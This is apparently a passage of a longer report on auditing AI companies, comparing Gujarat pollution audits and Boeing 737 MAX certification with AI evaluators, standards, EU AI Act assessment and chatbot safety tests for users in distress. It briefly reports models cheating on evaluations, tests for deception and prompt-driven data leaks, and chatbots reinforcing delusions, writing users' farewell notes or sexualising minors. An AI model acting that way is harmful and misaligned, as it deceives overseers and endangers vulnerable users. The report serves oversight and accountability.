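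Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The clearest improvement was in water pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

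The four reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. For example, without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

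### What carries over to AI

An AI company that chooses and pays its auditor gives the auditor the same incentive that a factory would. The Gujarat results are therefore a good reason to distrust this arrangement, even when the auditor is certified and in theory faces severe penalties. They don't show how common false AI audits are, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

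The rechecks are harder to copy for AI audits because auditors have no agreed way to measure AI products. Two technicians who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, by contrast, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. A regulator that paid AI auditors for accuracy would first have to decide which scoring rule was right. Otherwise, the bonus would reward auditors for making the same choices as whoever did the rechecks.

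A second auditor could recheck the more factual parts of an audit, such as the number of test runs recorded in the computer logs. This would expose an auditor who hadn't done the work, but it would be much less useful for checking a judgment, such as whether a model is likely to deceive its users.

The number of audits matters too. If a regulator rechecks one report in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor whose only client is one frontier developer, and who falsifies one report, has only a 20% chance. But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could recheck part of every audit.

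Honest reports also led to cleaner factories because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories, and it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. An honest AI audit will change less if nobody acts on a bad result.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

A regulator can also let a company's own employees do part of the certifying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft designs met its rules. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

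*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) calls this arrangement "conflicted representation". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the condition "catastrophic". Four of the authorised employees knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

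The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but the transport department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. The inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure the authorised employees were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

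These employees were reviewing their own company's work with a regulator's authority, so we can learn little from the case about how outside auditors behave. But it shows that people who know about a danger may not report it when their employer controls their careers. It also suggests that handing audits to a government agency would not remove every conflict of interest. The committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

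### Who audits AI companies now

The organisations that examine frontier developers are funded in different ways. METR relies mainly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it does use "significant free tokens" to run the companies' models. Its donors could also influence it, since people who give money to prevent AI disasters may be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones. METR hasn't always considered itself an auditor. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

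Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks clients to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. These rules prevent the most direct kind of influence, but a client who dislikes the result can still hire another evaluator next time.

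The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes and studies frontier AI audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts free model access from frontier developers but no cash. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. An insurer could benefit if audits became routine, and AVERI exists to promote them. Both interests are reasons for caution when Brundage and colleagues recommend more auditing, though their arguments may still be right.

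People also move between the companies and the organisations that examine them. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR has to compete directly with frontier companies for staff, because checking the companies' safety arguments requires people who know the latest research. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in their old company. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may not want to offend it. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this rule doesn't cover the hope of a future job.

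Auditors have little protection against losing access, because a company that is unhappy with an evaluator can stop inviting it without giving a reason. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the project. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without publicity. METR did keep control of the final text, and it sent the companies a draft a week before publication for information rather than approval.

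Evaluators who work inside a company have better access, but may find it harder to stay independent. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, who calls Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will go to staff drinks and become friends with the people they should be criticising. He also objects to Anthropic's right to redact sensitive information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. That limit is useful, but an outsider would have to see the removed passages to know whether Anthropic had kept to it.

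Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Keeping auditors out of the building would therefore leave them less informed. It would be better to let them in, rotate the individual auditors regularly, and have colleagues who never work at the company review their conclusions.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

Random assignment and pooled fees come closest to removing the conflict of interest, because a company can't reward a lenient auditor with more work. They are harder to arrange for frontier AI than they were in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer and one has to withdraw because of its ties to the developer, only two remain in the draw. Both may hope to sell the developer other services, so the rules would have to limit such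 sales, as US law already does for auditors of financial accounts. An association of AI companies would be a poor choice to run the pool, because its members would all benefit from lenient auditors.

A less drastic option is for the company to pay in advance. In 2008 New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies agreed to require upfront payment for ratings. An AI company that had already paid couldn't threaten to withhold the fee, though it could still choose a different auditor the next year.

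Requiring companies to change auditors regularly is probably a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a factory, and false reports were still common. The next auditor also wants to be hired, so the factory can shop for a lenient one every three years. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation in 2002, but it didn't become law. In AI, a new auditor may also need months to learn how a company works. Rotating individuals within an audit team loses less of that knowledge.

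Disclosing ties is easy, and companies and auditors could start immediately. Auditors could list their fees, free access to models, shareholdings and recent job changes, and say who was allowed to edit the report. Disclosure helps readers decide whom to trust, but it doesn't show how far a particular tie has changed the findings, or remove the auditor's incentive to please the company that pays it.

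Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but somebody also has to check the work of accredited ones. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a non-profit body that decides which auditors may practise, and investigates and fines them. Gujarat's regulator could also bar dishonest auditors, but it considered the audits so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality, so auditors had little to fear. Accreditation under ISO standards and California's auditor registry will have the same problem if nobody re-examines a sample of the audits.

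### Cost, expertise and timing

Many businesses oppose compulsory audits. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) collects their objections, including an estimate from the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Supporters replied that this is small compared with the cost of developing an AI system. Either side can be right, depending on the size of the company. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost a company with $2 million in annual revenue at least 15% of it, but would cost one with $10 billion at most 0.006%. The expense is a reason to exempt small companies or give them simpler audits, but not a reason to exempt the largest developers.

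NTIA thinks the costs are manageable and lists suggestions such as building on companies' internal reviews and letting auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data. The second could save money but weaken the audit, because auditors who can ask only approved questions may miss unexpected problems. The results in Gujarat are a reason not to choose the cheapest audit, since the reformed audits there cost nearly twice as much as the ordinary ones, many of which were cheap because auditors had skipped the measurements.

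The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious obstacle. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that person's work. These experts are expensive. AllMind AI reports that AVERI wants $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, including any other costs. Compulsory audits would give firms a reason to train more people, but in the meantime unqualified firms might take the work. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring audits of the few largest developers first.

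Business groups also told NTIA that compulsory audits were premature. One human-resources association said there were no mature, accepted standards for judging bias in AI hiring tools. NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards but still favoured requiring independent evaluations where the risks justify them, partly because they help check false claims. Farley, another commenter, expected market incentives to favour lax audits, so waiting for the market to produce good ones may not work either.

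The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people. Gujarat had a similar problem, where a legal audit requirement gave polluting factories official-looking evidence of compliance for years. A legislature could start before standards are complete by having auditors examine claims they can already check, such as whether a company has disclosed every safety test it ran. It could also have someone other than the company choose the auditor from the start.

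## Standards and certificates

A company that wants an outsider's approval today will probably buy a certificate. Published rules cover both the companies that seek certificates and the bodies that issue them. However, a certificate covers only what is in the underlying standard, and the main AI standards set requirements for how a company manages its work rather than for how its products behave.

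### The chain behind a certificate

A standards body publishes a list of requirements. A certifying body audits a company against those requirements and issues a certificate if the company meets them. An accreditor checks that the certifying body is competent and impartial.

The certifying body DQS describes a two-stage audit for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. In the first stage, auditors mostly read documents and decide whether the company is ready. In the second, they check whether staff do what the documents require. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year.

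The accounting firm Sensiba reports that ANAB, a US accreditor, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management to the general rules for certifying bodies. The first accredited certifiers therefore started work before these requirements were final, although drafts already existed. A customer looking at an early certificate could ask whether an accreditor has since checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

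ISO/IEC's final draft of those rules bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". These rules stop certifiers from approving their own work. But the company still chooses and pays the certifier, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors, and the accreditor is the main safeguard against leniency.

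### What each instrument examines

| Instrument | What it covers | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certifying body | Certificate for the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations under 42001 | An accreditor | Accreditation of the certifying body |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advice on managing AI risks | Nobody, unless the organisation hires someone | None |
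| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over its systems and data | An accounting firm | Report with the accountants' opinion |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | The standard's owner and an audit firm | Certificate for the agent, with tests at least quarterly |

ISO describes 42001 as suitable for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. The Estonian standards body EVS lists the standard's main subjects, which include leadership, risk assessment, internal audits and corrective action. An annex contains suggested controls, and a company has to justify leaving any of them out.

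The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies use it voluntarily, and NIST doesn't certify them, so a company that says it follows the framework is reporting a self-review unless it has also paid for an audit.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a SOC 2 examination, accountants check a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. These reports are useful to customers who worry about leaked data, but accountants could give a favourable opinion on a chatbot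 company's security without reading any of the chatbot's answers.

The criteria may soon change. AICPA & CIMA's *Audit & Assurance* lists a proposed update dated 28 October 2026, and the *Journal of Accountancy* reports that the public can comment until mid-January. The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

AIUC-1 covers the product more directly. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), tests AI agents and also sells insurance for them. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with tests of the agent at least every quarter. Fieldguide also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. According to KPMG, other holders of AIUC-1 certificates include the coding tool Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and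 KPMG itself.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The combination makes sense because the accountants can check who has access to customers' data, and AIUC can check whether an attacker can prompt an AI agent to reveal it.

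Quarterly tests also find problems sooner than yearly visits. If a fault appears at a random time between two quarterly tests, customers will use the faulty agent for about 46 days on average before the next test. With yearly tests, the average would be about six months. These figures assume that the next test catches the fault. If each quarterly test has a 50% chance of catching it, the average rises to about 137 days.

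The weakness of AIUC-1 is that one company, AIUC, does so much of the work. Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, explains that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects other evidence. AIUC also owns the standard and accredits the auditors, so there is no independent accreditor. Its insurance business gives it some reason to be strict, because it may have to pay when an agent it insures fails. But it gains customers by issuing certificates, and the customer chooses which agent to submit and which audit firm to hire.

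### A valid certificate and a dangerous chatbot

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The company has identified dangerous advice as a risk. Pharmacists have written 1,000 test questions, and managers have set a pass mark of 98% safe answers. The chatbot scores 98.5%, the responsible manager approves the release, and the company sets up a procedure for complaints. A month later, the chatbot tells a user that it is safe to combine two drugs whose combination can kill.

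The certificate can still be valid. An auditor would have found a risk assessment, a test, an approval and a complaints procedure, all of which meet the standard's requirements. If users ask 20,000 questions a month and those questions resemble the test, a failure rate of 1.5% means 300 unsafe answers a month. The auditor might think 98% is far too low, but the standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers that would rule out the company's choice.

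AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* distinguishes the standard, which focuses on an organisation's practices and processes, from laws such as the EU AI Act, which deal with individual AI systems and emphasise product safety.

The auditor may also never have looked at this chatbot. It might fall outside the certificate's stated scope, or the company might have launched it after the last visit. Auditors also work from samples, so if the company runs 40 AI projects and the auditor picks five at random, the chance that the chatbot is among them is 12.5%.

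The certificate would be at greater risk if the company had released the chatbot with a score of 97%, below its own pass mark, or had ignored complaints about it. Either would suggest that the management system wasn't working. A certifying body that found out could demand corrections, carry out a special audit, or suspend or withdraw the certificate. Even in the original example, the company has to investigate the fatal advice and correct what caused it. Certification helps with this because a company with good records is more likely to find the cause, though not in time to protect the first user.

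The certifier's insurance is unlikely to help that user either. ISO/IEC requires certifying bodies to be insured against injury, damage and financial loss, but its final draft notes that "this is not product liability". The insurance relates to failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001 during certification.

A company that wants a mark of conformity on the chatbot itself needs a separate product certification scheme. ISO (2025) says certification of the management system can form part of such a scheme. The scheme would also need criteria for the product, such as a limit on how often a medicines chatbot may give unsafe advice. Likewise, earning a seal for school products or an accreditation in health care, or passing an audit under a state law, doesn't establish that a product is safe if the criteria cover only procedures.

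### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Before selling such a system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. The Act lets many makers do the assessment themselves. Others need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

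| AI system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric uses on the high-risk list: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | The maker, if it fully applies the relevant official standards; otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses on the list, such as hiring, exam grading and credit scoring | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices | The maker or a notified body, as the product's own law provides | 2 August 2028 |
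| Systems that are not high-risk, including many ordinary chatbots | No conformity assessment under the Act | – |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates in an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were late, so as of December 2026 no maker has had to complete one of these assessments.

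Products already on sale get further relief. If a company lawfully sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements won't apply to it unless the company later changes its design significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but companies have an incentive to describe their changes as minor.

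When a maker assesses its own system, it checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity. This is still a self-review, but authorities can demand the documents and impose fines. The Act also sets the requirements, so the maker can't leave out a subject on which its product does badly.

Makers of biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor, only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to meet the law, and common specifications are a substitute that the European Commission adopts. While neither exists, these makers would need an outside assessment. Once the standards are available, more makers will be able to assess themselves, though good standards could make those self-assessments stricter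 than an assessment that a notified body does without standards.

The European Union clarified in the amendments that adding high-risk AI to a product does not in itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. The manufacturer can still self-assess if the product's own law allows this under harmonised standards and the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendments removed machinery from this system. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

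Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products if they meet requirements that include independence and competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The amendments also changed who chooses the notified body in a few cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they widened the role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which now supervises most systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the maker applies to the Commission, which assigns a notified body. As in the Gujarat reforms, the company doesn't choose its auditor, but it still pays the auditor directly instead of through Gujarat's pooled fees. The change will probably affect few systems, since biometric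 uses are currently the only ones on the high-risk list that can need a notified body.

The medicines chatbot might not be subject to any of this. Answering questions about medicines is not itself a use on the high-risk list. Whether medical-device law covers the chatbot depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it.

### Are there measurable safety standards yet?

No widely accepted standard for general chatbots and agents sets a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour and a method for measuring it. The EU is still waiting for standards on high-risk systems, and Brundage and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI. AIUC-1 is a partial exception because it includes repeated tests of behaviour, but it is one company's standard for agents that businesses submit.

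A measurable standard for the medicines chatbot would have to define an unsafe answer, specify which users' questions to sample, and set a maximum failure rate and the number of answers to test. Suppose the maximum is one unsafe answer in 1,000, and a chatbot with exactly that failure rate must have no more than a 5% chance of passing. With a random sample of 3,000 answers, a chatbot would pass only if none were unsafe, and one with half the permitted failure rate would pass only 22% of the time. With 30,000 answers, the standard could allow up to 20 unsafe answers, and the same chatbot would pass about 92% of the time.

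The larger test is therefore much fairer to good products, but it requires grading ten times as many answers. Pharmacists would also have to agree on what counts as unsafe, and the sample would need updating as people's questions changed. These problems are difficult, but they seem more manageable for one narrow use than for a chatbot that people ask about everything. A standards body could reasonably start with medicines or self-harm before attempting a general safety score.

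### The industry's proposed standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a body that could write some of these standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces their talks to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI had confirmed the companies' plan on 15 September.

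Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese report on the same plan, adds that the body would support outside safety tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, and decide what qualifications auditors need. The planners had not settled whether it would test models itself.

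Common qualifications for auditors would fill a gap. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, complains that a White House accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but the complaint is fair, because two companies could both claim to have met the same commitment after audits of very different quality.

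Common tests would help too, since system cards are hard to compare. The US government already tests some models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Five leading developers have agreed to take part, but The Next Web points out that the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a release. An industry body that ran more tests would add little to this unless it also published its pass marks and reported which models had failed.

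The planned AI standards body would have none of the legal backing of FINRA, to which it has been compared. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured bodies that could limit access to models deemed too dangerous. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. A body without federal oversight could restrict a model only if the developer had agreed to obey, and the developer could presumably leave.

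Companies that dislike the rules may never join. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against such a body. The founding companies would also write their own rules, so they might choose tests they already pass or requirements that only large companies can afford. Giving outsiders a majority on the board would reduce that risk.

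Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems. The proposed body could supply the standards and the reporting methods if its members agreed. It would need a law to impose the duty, or contracts with penalties that a member couldn't escape by resigning. Even then, rules for frontier developers might not cover a small company that builds a medicines chatbot on one of their models.

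## Chatbots and toys sold to the public

People who use a chatbot at home rarely see a certificate for it, so they have to rely on what the company publishes and on tests by researchers and campaign groups. These sources can reach opposite conclusions about the same product. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a large improvement in how ChatGPT answered people in mental distress. Two weeks earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit campaigning against harmful online content, had reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave more harmful answers than its predecessor.

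### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025. The company claimed in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the update had cut unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%. An answer was unsatisfactory if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guides to good behaviour. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

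| Measurement | Who graded | Compared with | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer bad answers | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Difficult test conversations | Psychiatrists and psychologists | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer | 39% fewer | 42% fewer |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations per subject | Software | August version of GPT-5 | Good answers rose from 77% to 91% | From 27% to 92% | From 50% to 97% |

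The headline claim comes from real conversations, where the relevant cases are rare and hard to find. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that small differences in method could change these figures considerably. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, so 0.15% would be about 1.5 million people if that share has stayed the same.

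The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the answers improved by a standard other than OpenAI's. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers, but agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. OpenAI also reported each percentage reduction without the underlying rates, so a 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%.

The scores assigned by software probably exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this selection and identifies the graders as language models. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each mishandle 20% of prompts, but the failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old version's failures, the old version would score 0% and the new one 80%, even though neither is safer. OpenAI's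 test was surely less extreme, and the other measurements also showed an improvement.

OpenAI had not yet created the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance when it released the August version. The public therefore learned about the 27% score only after OpenAI had replaced the model. The addendum also shows that the new version still broke OpenAI's policy in 11% of difficult cases involving self-harm instructions, down from about 20%.

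### The test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o

CCDH sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in 9%.

The difference in harmful answers could be due to chance. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 percentage points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it. The difference in encouragement is far too large to be due to chance, but the harm it does is harder to judge, because a suicidal person may benefit from a conversation that leads to a helpline but not from an offer to draft a farewell note.

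Both organisations can be right because they tested different versions. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that CCDH's results did not reflect the October update. OpenAI measured most of its improvement against the August version, so its figures are compatible with CCDH's finding that GPT-5 had been unsafe. GPT-5 could have been worse than GPT-4o in August and better in October.

OpenAI and CCDH also used different standards. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it safely could in cases where earlier models would have refused. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's claim that this method prevented fewer unsafe answers. CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it contained dangerous details, even next to a warning. OpenAI's October figures didn't cover drugs or eating disorders separately, so they don't show whether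 the update fixed those answers. CCDH could have checked by sending the same 120 prompts to the new version.

OpenAI also objected that CCDH had tested the model through the API, without some of the protections in ChatGPT. The objection was fair, but a later study gives reason to doubt that the missing protections made much difference.

### Tests of newer models

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants, or about four for each pairing. The variants were released between May 2024 and July 2026. Software graded the conversations for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts helped define.

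The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. This supports OpenAI's claim that training can make answers to people in crisis much safer, although Transluce could test the older models only through the API. For newer models, it also tested the apps, which were not generally safer than the API except for their banners with crisis resources.

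Some dangerous answers are now harder to recognise. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly combine help and harm in one answer, for example by urging a user to seek support while writing the user's farewell note. CCDH had made a similar complaint about GPT-5's warnings.

Transluce had more access than most outside testers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised patterns from real conversations, which made its invented users more realistic. But it did not check the companies' records, so this was still an outside test. Transluce also published a template of its contracts with the companies.

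In October 2026 Scale AI, a data company, published a less encouraging result from its own test, DistressBench. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but did not refer them to crisis services in about 35% of conversations. The problem was worst in conversations with several messages. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) also describes chatbots as good at spotting distress but not at directing people to help.

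DistressBench is consistent with Transluce's results, because a chatbot can sympathise with a suicidal user without encouraging suicide and still never mention a helpline. If Scale AI tested the models without their apps, it would also have missed the banners. Scale AI may have a conflict of interest, because Meta, which competes with all three developers, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that recognising risk emerging slowly over a conversation was a "difficult, long-term challenge". In September it released MentalHealthBench, a public test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The test covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. Outsiders can now run it on any model, though companies can also train their models on it.

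### How Common Sense Media rates AI products

Common Sense Media tests products as a family would use them. For a study with Brainstorm, a psychiatry lab at Stanford, it used teen accounts with their protections on. Testers tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions common among teenagers, in both single messages and longer conversations. A pass-or-fail part of the assessment covered whether the chatbot recognised that the user might be in danger. Common Sense Media (2025) concluded that all four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but were still unsafe for teenagers with other conditions, such as eating disorders or psychosis.

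A full assessment also covers subjects such as trustworthiness, use of data and transparency, and ends with an overall risk level, the worst of which is "Unacceptable". Common Sense Media has "Red Lines" for five severe harms. A product can therefore get a very poor rating for failing in a few dangerous situations, even if it handles most conversations well. This is a sensible way to advise parents, but the rating doesn't show them how often the product fails.

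On 7 October 2026 Common Sense Media gave its worst rating to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had announced in August. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. The product reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parents' accounts received no alerts. Common Sense Media asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

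If alerts worked independently on each account, 13 accounts without an alert would mean, with 95% confidence, that they worked less than about 21% of the time. But all of these accounts were new, so a single fault or delay affecting new accounts could explain every failure. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that the product failed on three of the five Red Lines. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. An auditor could check this claim in OpenAI's logs, which would show whether the system failed to detect the danger, detected it but did not trigger an alert, or tried to send an alert and failed. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, notes that OpenAI also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, but a general report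 on use cannot replace those logs.

Common Sense Media also rates smaller companies' products. Its *AI Mental Health Apps* gives the worst rating to Wysa, an app with 6 million users that accepts children as young as 13. The app played adult sexual games with testers posing as 13-year-olds and let teenagers leave its suicide-crisis procedure after a single denial.

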